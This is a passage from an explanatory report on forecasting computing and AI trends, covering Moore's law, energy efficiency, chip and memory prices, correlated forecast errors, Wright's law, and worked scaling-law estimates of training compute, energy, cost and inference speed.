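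Expectations can make a firm willing to pay for the next step, but they do not make the step cheaper. According to a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If the industry's revenue doubled every eight years, the cost of one factory as a share of that revenue would double after eight years and quadruple after sixteen. Firms would drop out one by one, even if all of them still believed in Moore's law. AMD's Chris Hall told Digital Trends that "we can't afford to keep doubling" because silicon has become so expensive, although the company knows how to build the larger chips.

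The same question applies to AI spending, on a larger scale. According to *Media Monitor*, six of the largest data-centre operators are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their 2025 record. Each has a reason to keep up with the others, but five more doublings would bring their total spending to $22 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of what the world economy now produces. Coordination may therefore sustain this growth for a few more years, but it cannot do so for ten.

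### Computations per joule

The best-documented slowdown is in energy efficiency. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues reported that the number of computations a computer performs per unit of electricity at full speed had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. A single exponential accounted for more than 98% of the variation. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) presented the result as a successor to Moore's law, backed by six decades of data.

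By then the trend had been broken for about ten years. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* explains that Koomey had not looked at the years after 2000 separately. When he did, using the same data, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years. New data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend line. This match is better evidence of the slowdown than the reanalysis alone, because Koomey had not used the AMD data to find the break.

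The law fit a long record well, which made it convincing, but the length of the record also made this large change hard to see. Between 2000 and 2011, the old rate implied a 129-fold gain and the new one a 19-fold gain, so the original line was too high by a factor of about seven. Because the whole record covered more than eleven orders of magnitude, that gap takes up well under a tenth of the axis on a logarithmic plot. A forecaster can guard against this by fitting the last ten years separately, though this makes the estimate of the drift much less certain.

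Supercomputers show a similar slowdown. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the efficiency of the best machines doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) puts the record at 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 and 65.39 billion in 2023, which is a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Growth in supercomputer speed held up for longer. *Green HPC* (2024) cites a study by the compilers of the Top500 list that dates the slowdown in speed to 2008 and links it to slower growth in the number of components. Builders could apparently compensate for weaker chips by adding more of them, so a break in one metric took years to affect another.

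Koomey and AMD engineer Naffziger argued that full-speed efficiency had become the wrong metric for most computers. A typical computer runs at full speed only 1 to 2% of the time, so its energy use while idle matters more. They estimated efficiency in typical use by dividing a machine's computing capability by its average energy use over a normal year. On this measure, the efficiency of AMD's notebook processors doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Server efficiency also doubled every 1.7 years in typical use, but only every 2.9 years at full speed.

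The new metric is better for someone buying a laptop, but it does not show that the old trend survived. Its faster growth came from cutting the energy used while idle, and that saving is limited. If idling takes 90% of a laptop's energy, eliminating it gives a tenfold gain, or a little over three doublings. After that, efficiency in typical use can improve only as fast as efficiency at full speed. Koomey and Naffziger likewise wrote in Electronic Design that they expected gains in typical use to slow as idle power approached zero. Data centres that run AI models are busy much more of the time than laptops, so they already depend on the slower trend.

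### Transistors per chip up to 2025

Claims about the end of Moore's law have often relied on a few famous chips. In November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a public database of CPUs and GPUs that allows much broader comparisons. The database grew out of CPU data that Koomey began collecting about five years earlier and his joint project with Neil Thompson's group at MIT (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

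Koomey had shown some of the results a month earlier. His graph compares the transistor counts of CPUs from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years, and the counts have fallen behind that line. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". In slides from Koomey (2011), the count doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006, faster than the two-year rule. The two datasets may not match exactly, but together they suggest that the shortfall developed mostly in the past two decades.

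The new graph uses the geometric mean of each year's CPUs, which averages their logarithms and so keeps a single huge chip from dominating a year. The result also depends on the mix of products. If manufacturers release more small, low-power CPUs, the mean falls even if the largest chips keep growing. Moore's 1975 graph tracked the most complex chips, and TechInsights compared the 4004 with a giant GPU. Those measures can keep doubling every two years while the average CPU falls behind.

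Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what the forecast is for. The record chip is a reasonable guide to what engineers can build for a customer willing to pay, but forecasts of ordinary computers' performance should put more weight on the average, where growth has slowed.

### Memory and AI chip prices

Prices can move against a trend much faster than technology can. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised its contract price for a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September to $239, an increase of 60%. Memory makers had moved production towards the special memory used in AI chips, while data centres were buying more ordinary memory. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices of ordinary DRAM to rise another 55 to 60% in the first quarter.

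Under the random walk from the DRAM example, the expected change in the logarithm of the price over these two months was −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The actual change was +0.47, about three and a half standard deviations higher. It undid a little more than a year of normal progress. Yearly data average out short spikes, so they understate how much prices vary for someone who has to buy memory in a particular month.

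The effect of this increase on a ten-year forecast depends on whether the forecaster treats it as permanent or temporary. In a random walk it is permanent, so the whole forecast price path moves up by 60%. Before the increase, the median forecast was that DRAM would become 90 times cheaper in ten years. Measured from the same September price, the forecast is now 56 times cheaper. With a fixed trend line and temporary noise, the forecast stays at 90. Past prices give some support to the fixed trend, because memory prices also rose steeply in 2017 and fell back in 2019 once supply caught up. The random walk has forecast better on average across technologies, but a shortage with a known cause tends to fade.

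The trend in the price-performance of AI chips seems to have broken upward in mid-2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate of 6% a year from then to the end of 2025 would have expected a gain of about 9%, but the actual gain was about 130%.

The acceleration looks more like a step between chip generations than a break in the trend. Each chip's price-performance changes little while it is on sale. In Epoch AI's figures, the price-performance of Nvidia's H100 improved by 25% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, through price cuts and inflation. Almost all of the acceleration came from buyers switching to the next generation, Blackwell, whose share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The longer record also suggests a steady trend. Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which works out to 49% a year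 over nine years, the same as the average rate since 2023.

For a metric that moves in steps, the length of the record matters more than the number of data points. Twelve quarterly figures contain only one change of generation. A forecaster would find stagnation or rapid growth depending on whether they measured the trend between two changes or during one.

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter looks more like a trend that truly broke. According to Epoch AI, it grew about sixfold a year in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over two years, the 2023 rate would have produced a 36-fold increase, compared with a little over 6-fold at the later rate.

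### Breaks in the upward direction

Some forecasts have failed because progress was faster than expected. The clearest recent example comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. The periods covered by the two rates overlap, because companies were still releasing non-reasoning models in early 2025.

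In June 2024 the best model scored 130. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached 142 by June 2026. Instead, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, a gain of 32 points rather than 12. The earlier scores showed no sign of this faster growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more carefully. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, to four measures of AI capability. It repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier data and scored the curve's predictions for the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best choice overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up without establishing its exact rate. This is Goodman's problem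 with real data, since two lines and a smooth acceleration both fit the past but give different forecasts for the next few years.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works best. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

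The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, reported in its newsletter, put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. If statistical methods cannot date a break to within half a year even in hindsight, a forecaster has little hope of recognising one in its first few months.

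Trends can also break with a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 trends. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a hundred years of earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons produced the largest, increasing explosive power per kilogram by an amount equivalent to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

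None of those ten events was a jump in computing performance. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the current era of AI, and found that it was not even a ten-year jump in accuracy. The first reasoning models made a smaller jump still. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 5 points above the earlier ECI trend, which is less than one year of progress at the old rate. It was important because ECI scores grew faster afterwards.

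The study cannot give a reliable rate for how often trends jump, because AI Impacts found many of its cases by asking for examples of sudden progress, so jumps are probably overrepresented. The study does show that very large jumps are possible, while a random walk fitted to a smooth record would assign them almost no probability.

### How old forecasts have scored

Published forecasts can also help us judge whether computing trends are dependable. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, a much higher share than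 in any other field.

Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. Computing components kept getting more capable and cheaper, so forecasters could work out when a product would become affordable. In fields without such a trend, they had to guess when someone would make a breakthrough. This is good evidence that extending trends worked in computing from 1967 to 2000. But growth in computations per joule began to slow around 2000, so a forecaster today cannot count on the same advantage.

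*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts from many sources and fields. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though nothing in the data explained why. Of the nine features the study examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods gave more accurate predictions of when.

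Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which is a reason not to correct every trend forecast downwards to allow for a slowdown. Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar advantage for information technology in military forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020. Those forecasts were more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Unlike Albright's sample, they cover the two decades after Dennard scaling began to fail, so the advantage did not depend entirely on Dennard scaling.

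Most of the forecasts in these studies concern events, such as whether a certain product would exist by a certain year. An event forecast can be right even if the underlying trend is wrong by a large factor. Someone who predicted in 2000 that people would carry powerful computers in their pockets by 2015 was right, although computations per joule had grown about 14 times less by then than the old trend implied. An error that large would matter to a buyer who needs to estimate an electricity bill.

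## What is gained by projecting several metrics together?

To estimate a data centre's electricity bill in 2030, a forecaster needs to know how many operations it will run, how much energy each will need and what electricity will cost. The forecaster could extend each trend separately and multiply the results. But the separate forecasts may be inconsistent and imply, for instance, more computing than anyone could pay for. Their errors may also be related, in which case treating them as independent makes the estimated range for the bill too narrow or too wide. Joint projection addresses both problems by building the links between metrics into the forecast, so its reliability depends on how well those links are modelled.

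### Identities, engineering relations and correlations

Projecting linked metrics together can reveal forecasts that contradict each other. The compute in a training run equals, by definition, the dollars spent on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar bought. If forecasts of compute, spending and compute per dollar break this accounting identity, at least one of them is wrong, however the technology develops. The identity also lets any two of the metrics determine the third. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and about $2 million to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about $500 million. Compute rose about 1,600-fold and spending 250-fold, so compute per dollar must have risen about 6.5-fold.

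An engineering relation, such as the one between a training run's compute and the power it draws, depends on how current machines work and can change when their design changes. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while power needs grew much more slowly. Over ten years, chips became 12 times more efficient, shorter number formats saved a further factor of 8, and training runs became 4 times longer, which spread the work over more time. Together these changes cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 384, or about 1.8 a year, so power grew by a factor of about 4 ÷ 1.8 = 2.2 a year.

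Developers can only remove so many bits from a number, so the saving from shorter formats cannot continue for long. Without that saving, the yearly factor of 1.8 falls to about 1.5, and power has to grow 2.7-fold a year to sustain the same growth in compute. After three years, a training run would draw 20 times today's power instead of 11 times. A forecaster who extended only the power trend would have no reason to expect this increase.

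Forecasters also use engineering relations to estimate metrics that companies do not publish. OpenAI's data-centre power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. After allowing for more efficient chips, Epoch AI concludes that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

A correlation is a pattern of metrics moving together, with no definition or known mechanism that requires it. Strong correlations are easy to find in computing because the logarithms of any two exponential trends are straight lines, which correlate perfectly. They can also fail quickly. A forecaster might use the number of AI chips shipped as a proxy for the computing power shipped, because both usually rise together. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65%. By Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of those shipments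 doubled because the mix shifted to more powerful chips. A forecast of computing power based on the chip count would have been about a sixth too low after three months.

### Compute, spending and price

In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate of 5-fold for frontier language models. This agreement looks like strong confirmation that all three trends are right.

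The match is weak evidence, though. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in compute is 4- to 6-fold a year. With spending growing 3.5-fold, any growth in price-performance between 14% and 71% a year would put the product inside that interval. The periods also differ, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. And the result depends on which spending series the forecaster picks. Epoch AI's figure for large-scale models of all kinds, including ones for images and games, is 2.4-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 3.6, which is below the interval.

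The price-performance figure also does not exactly match the term in the identity. Epoch AI divides the peak speed of chips by their purchase price, but the identity uses the operations a developer actually gets for each dollar of training cost. That number depends on how much of the time the chips are busy, on the cost of servers, networking and energy, and on the number format. Halving the number of bits can double a chip's FLOP/s, but this leaves Epoch AI's measure unchanged because it multiplies speed by bits.

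These differences can be large for individual models. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two game-playing systems, were published six weeks apart in 2019. Epoch AI's estimates imply that AlphaStar got about 65 times as much compute per dollar, a gap too large to be explained by changes in chip prices over six weeks.

A more basic problem is that the estimates share data. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Epoch AI researchers estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the number of chip-hours by the cost of a chip-hour. Developers often don't report chip-hours, but researchers can estimate them by dividing the model's training compute by the speed its chips achieved. The cost of a chip-hour depends on how fast chips lose value, and the paper takes that rate from the trend in GPU price-performance.

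Compute and price-performance both go into the spending estimate. If the compute figure for a model is double the true value, and its chip-hours are calculated from that figure, its estimated cost is also double the true value and the identity still balances. The agreement between 5.2 and 5 is therefore partly a check that Epoch AI's arithmetic is consistent. It would be much better evidence if the spending figures came from the developers' accounts.

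Training compute also equals the product of chip speed, the number of chips, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed achieved. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the first three and found that they grew by factors of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 a year. Their product is 3.6, but training compute for the same class of models grew 4.2-fold a year. Part of the gap may come from the omitted share of peak speed, which seems to have risen slightly. Most of it comes from missing data, because each trend is based on a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with data on all three quantities, their product grew 4.3-fold a year. Trends fitted separately can therefore violate an identity that holds for every model.

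Splitting compute into these parts is still useful because one of them, training time, may soon reach a limit. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Over three years, compute would grow about 46-fold instead of 125-fold.

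Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. The training run would use the same number of chip-hours, so its cost would hardly change, but developers would have to buy more hardware in advance. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, while the share of its value used up in training, plus energy, came to only $40 million. A forecast of training costs alone would not show the extra demand for capital.

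### How linked errors combine

Taking logarithms turns the identity into a sum, in which log compute equals log spending plus log price-performance. The variance of a sum is

Var(s + p) = Var(s) + Var(p) + 2 Cov(s, p)

where s and p are the two logarithms and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be above or below their forecasts together. Multiplying separate forecasts as if they were independent leaves out the last term.

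Suppose a forecast for some future year has a standard deviation of 0.6 for log spending and 0.4 for log price-performance. These are invented numbers, but the effect of the covariance is easy to see:

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of log compute | 95% range around the central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 2.8 times lower to 2.8 times higher |
| 0 | 0.72 | 4.1 times lower to 4.1 times higher |
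| 0.5 | 0.87 | 5.5 times lower to 5.5 times higher |

The sign of the correlation between spending and price-performance depends on how buyers behave. If a developer has decided to train a model of a certain size, a chip shortage that lowers price-performance forces it to spend more. The errors in the two forecasts then partly cancel, and total compute is more predictable than either part. But if cheap chips persuade investors to fund bigger projects, spending and price-performance rise together and total compute becomes less predictable.

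For a ratio, the covariance has the opposite effect. A data-centre owner may want to forecast the electricity bill relative to the cost of hardware. This depends on the difference between two logarithms, so the covariance term has a minus sign. A new generation of chips often improves both price-performance and energy efficiency, so the errors in those two forecasts may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecaster who assumes independence will make the range for the ratio too wide and the range for the product too narrow.

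Epoch AI's analysis of chip speed, chip numbers and training time gives a 10th to 90th percentile range for each growth rate, which allows a rough check of whether the three errors are independent. If they were, the top of the range for their product would be 1.40 times the bottom. In the models with data on all three, where any covariance is already included, the ratio is 1.38. Independence was close to right here, although the sets of models differ. The range for compute measured directly is much narrower, with a ratio of 1.24, probably because more models have a compute estimate than have data on all three parts. So when a good direct record of the total exists, the parts are more useful for explaining the trend than for putting a range on it.

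### Too many parameters for a short record

A statistician might prefer to estimate all the links at once. The standard tool is a vector autoregression, in which this year's change in each metric depends on last year's changes in all of them. With five metrics, the model has 45 parameters: 25 coefficients on last year's changes, 5 drifts, and 15 variances and covariances for the shocks. Twenty yearly changes in each metric supply only 95 usable data points, about two per parameter. With ten metrics, the model has 165 parameters and 190 data points. The random walk for a single cost series has only two parameters, a drift and a volatility.

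Even one correlation is hard to estimate from so little data. If two metrics are unrelated, twenty pairs of yearly changes will show a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 in 95% of cases. With eleven pairs, the number that Epoch AI's twelve quarters of price-performance data would provide, the range is −0.60 to 0.60. A forecaster could easily mistake a chance correlation for a real link and build it into every future year of the forecast.

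Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, use cost and production data for 51 technologies, but many of the series cover fewer than twenty years. They note that fitting more than one parameter to such short series often makes forecasts worse. They also doubt that the standard tests for cointegration would be reliable. Two series are cointegrated if each can wander but they never drift far apart, and this is the property a forecaster would most like to confirm before relying on a link between them.

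They kept the model very small and pooled information across technologies. They estimated separately for each technology how strongly its cost responds to production, but used a single value, 0.19, for the share of each shock that carries over into the next year. That value was the average over the technologies with usable estimates. In computing, forecasters can reduce the number of parameters further by imposing the identities that link the metrics. Someone who has forecast spending and price-performance can calculate compute from them without estimating a separate equation.

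### Wright's law

The simplest joint forecast links just two metrics, cost and cumulative production, which is the total number of units ever made. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft, is the claim that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As an equation,

c = aQ^(−w)

where c is the unit cost, Q is cumulative production and a is a constant. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a larger exponent w means faster improvement.

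In practice, Wright's law often gives nearly the same forecast as a trend line in time. Lafond and colleagues credit the explanation to a 1979 paper by Sahal. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

c = c₀e^(−mt) and Q = Q₀e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives

c = c₀(Q/Q₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. For DRAM, m is about 0.45 and g about 0.63, so w is 0.71 and each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 39% fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues estimated the exponent directly from yearly changes and got 0.68.

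The derivation does not depend on factories learning from experience. Any falling exponential and any rising one will produce a Wright's law, even if they are unrelated. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the world's cumulative production of solar panels grew at a rate of 0.32. Combining that with DRAM's rate of cost decline gives an exponent of 1.4, so DRAM becomes 62% cheaper each time cumulative solar panel production doubles. The equation may fit the past well, but that is no reason to expect a solar subsidy to lower the price of memory.

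Whether production drives cost matters when production growth changes. At a rate of 0.45 per year, the cost of DRAM falls about 90-fold in ten years. If cumulative production grows only half as fast, Wright's law implies that the rate of cost decline also halves, and the ten-year improvement is e^2.25, or about 9.5-fold. A forecaster who extends the cost trend in time, which Lafond and colleagues call Moore's law, still expects a 90-fold improvement.

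If growth halves in yearly rather than cumulative production, the effect takes longer to appear, because cumulative production includes all past units and its growth slows only gradually. With DRAM's figures, Wright's law then gives about a 15-fold improvement over ten years.

The error ranges overlap even when the central forecasts are this far apart. With independent shocks, the random walk's 95% range for DRAM runs from 6 to 1,400 times cheaper. If cumulative production grows at half its old rate, the formula that Lafond and colleagues derive for Wright's law gives a range from 1.3 times more expensive to about 120 times cheaper. Both forecasts would therefore be consistent with DRAM becoming 30 times cheaper. Showing which was right would require data from several technologies or a much larger change in production.

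Past data rarely show a clear difference between Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, and forecasts that extrapolate cost over time. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out booms and slumps. DRAM production had a volatility of 0.25 a year, but its cumulative production had a volatility of only 0.13 and so grew at a nearly steady rate. In hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, even though they supplied it with the actual future production. A forecaster has to predict production too. With DRAM's exponent, if cumulative production turns out to be half the forecast, the cost will be about 1.6 times higher than expected.

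Causation could also run from cost to production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite studies in which technology improved substantially with little production, and others in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. If production has no effect on cost, a government that subsidises it will pay for extra units without speeding up the decline in cost. The time trend is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate as long as production keeps growing at its usual rate. Wright's law can be used to estimate the effect of a subsidy or a slump, but only if there is separate evidence that production lowers costs.

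### When trend lines agree

Forecasters sometimes treat agreement between trends as evidence in itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that independent trends can corroborate one another, so confidence should increase when they converge. Their examples are growth in compute, how quickly AI models reach the top scores on benchmarks, and the length of tasks that models can complete.

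This is correct for independent trends, but independence is hard to come by. If n forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Adding more of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1.25.

The three trends in the RAND review are linked, because more training compute is one of the main reasons that benchmark scores and task lengths have risen, and evaluators often measure both on the same models. If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, all three trends would probably slow down together. Their past agreement makes a measurement error less likely, since the same mistake would have to appear in three different metrics, but it gives little protection against a simultaneous slowdown, which is the most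 serious risk to a ten-year forecast. A divergence would be more informative than agreement. If compute kept growing but scores stopped rising on benchmarks that still had room for improvement, forecasters would learn that the link between the two had weakened.

Sarma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They treat the shift towards earlier dates across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute as a stronger signal than any one of these sources, but warn that all the methods have serious limitations. Forecasters see the same new models and read each other's work, so their dates would probably shift together even if they were all overreacting. The forecasts also agree more on the direction of the shift than on the date.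 The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, while the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, though for a less demanding definition of AGI.

The review identifies a circular case. Large investments in AI suggest that well-informed companies expect rapid progress, but the companies that invest most also publish some of the most ambitious forecasts, which help to justify the investment. Counting the forecasts and the spending as separate evidence would therefore count the same belief twice.

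Shared data can produce agreement, just as shared causes can. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year using hardware purchase prices and 2.5-fold a year using cloud rental prices. Both methods multiply a price by the same estimates of chip-hours, so the agreement supports the price trends but is not evidence that the chip-hours are correct.

Cottier and colleagues also made a more independent check by comparing their estimates with a developer's reported cost. Meta's training log for its model OPT-175B implies a cost of about $2 million. The estimate from cloud prices was $1.5 million, and the estimate from hardware prices was $0.7 million. One model provides little evidence about a growth rate, but this comparison could expose errors that the two methods share.

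## How are loss, compute, memory, energy, latency and cost linked in AI systems?

The links between metrics are unusually explicit for AI models. Once a developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training text, simple formulas give the compute, and from that the training time, energy and cost. The model's size also determines how much memory it needs and limits how fast it can generate text. Some of these formulas are nearly identities, but others are engineering relations or depend on fitted constants.

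A hypothetical training run can illustrate each link. It uses 10,000 chips to train a model with 10¹¹ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 10¹³ tokens (words or word fragments).

### Loss and compute

The usual equation for a language model's loss after training is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for having finite data. The equation is an empirical fit, and why loss should follow power laws is a separate question.

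Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the five constants from more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of those runs from the coloured dots in a published chart. They found that the original constants fit the data poorly, mainly because the fitting software had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the results. Their corrected equation is

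L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the imaginary run, this gives 1.817 + 0.072 + 0.037, or a loss of about 1.93. The original, unrounded constants give 1.85. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest models in the data had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens. They also apply only to text like that used in those runs, so a developer with different data can't use 1.93 as a target.

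Compute follows from the same two choices:

C ≈ 6ND

To process a token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which makes six operations per parameter per token. The imaginary run therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, so it is less accurate for very long texts.

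A given amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. With the corrected constants, the ratio that gives the lowest loss is around 20 tokens per parameter, and the imaginary run uses 100. A model of 224 billion parameters trained on 4.5 trillion tokens would use the same compute and have a loss only 0.005 lower, but it would need more than twice as much memory to run. A developer who expects many users has good reason to train the smaller model on more text.

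### Time, energy and cost

Training time is compute divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve). The remaining steps use prices and specifications for Nvidia's H100. The power, electricity and rental figures are round-number assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
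| Useful speed per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 40% utilisation |
| Power per chip, with its share of servers, network and cooling | 1,400 watts |
| Electricity price | $0.08 per kilowatt-hour |
| Rental price | $2 per chip-hour |
| Memory per chip | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 3.35 terabytes per second |

Ten thousand chips provide 4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s, so the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. Well-optimised runs usually achieve between 35% and 50% of peak speed. This run would take about 20 days at 35% and 14 days at 50%. Adding chips shortens the run only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough.

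The run uses 4.2 million chip-hours. At 1,400 watts per chip, it consumes 5.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity and draws a steady 14 megawatts. At the chip's advertised efficiency of about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, it would consume only 1.2 gigawatt-hours. Most of the difference comes from utilisation, because the calculation assumes that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws full power. Servers and cooling then double the total.

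Renting the chips costs $8.3 million, including about $470,000 for electricity. The cost of owning them gives a rough check. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, so 10,000 of them cost $260 million. If their value falls evenly to zero over four years, they lose $3.1 million in 17 days. The rest of the rent has to cover servers, networking, buildings, electricity, idle time and the cloud company's profit.

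### Memory and the speed of the finished model

At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 200 gigabytes, so running it requires at least three chips. Training needs more memory because the system also stores the latest adjustments and running averages of past ones. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes across 20 chips, before counting intermediate results. This run has 10,000 chips, so total memory does not limit it.

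Memory bandwidth matters more once people start using the model. To generate one token, the chips have to read every parameter from memory. Three chips together can read 10 terabytes per second, so they read 200 gigabytes of parameters in 20 milliseconds. A standard eight-chip server takes 7.5 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 134 tokens per second, however fast the chips do arithmetic.

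The general rule is the roofline model:

time = max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The estimate uses the larger of the arithmetic time and the data-movement time, rather than their sum, because a chip can calculate and move data at once. On the eight-chip server, reading an 8,000-token prompt takes about 200 milliseconds of arithmetic but only 7.5 milliseconds of data movement, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic is the limit. Generating a token for one user takes 0.025 milliseconds of arithmetic and the same 7.5 milliseconds of data movement, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

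Serving many users at once uses that idle time, because the server reads the parameters once and applies them to every user's next token. But each user also has a cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, and the server must read that too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request to Kimi K2.6, a large open model. If the imaginary model's cache were the same size, arithmetic and data movement would take equally long at about 500 users. Three chips could not serve that many at once, because they have room for only about 140 caches after storing the model.

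Serving more users at once lowers the cost per token but slows the output each user receives. The eight-chip server rents for $16 an hour. With one user, it produces 134 tokens per second, at $33 per million tokens. With 500 users, it produces nearly 40,000 tokens per second, about 79 for each user, at 11 cents per million. The single user would pay about 300 times as much per token for text that arrives 1.7 times as fast. A forecast of the price of a token therefore also needs to specify a speed.

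These figures are ideal limits, and real systems are slower. Epoch AI's roofline estimates overstated speed by a factor of five on average when compared with 111 measured runs of a similar Kimi model. To match the measurements, Epoch had to assume that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and that each token takes a further 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling. Those corrections raise the imaginary model's time per token from 7.5 to 30 milliseconds.

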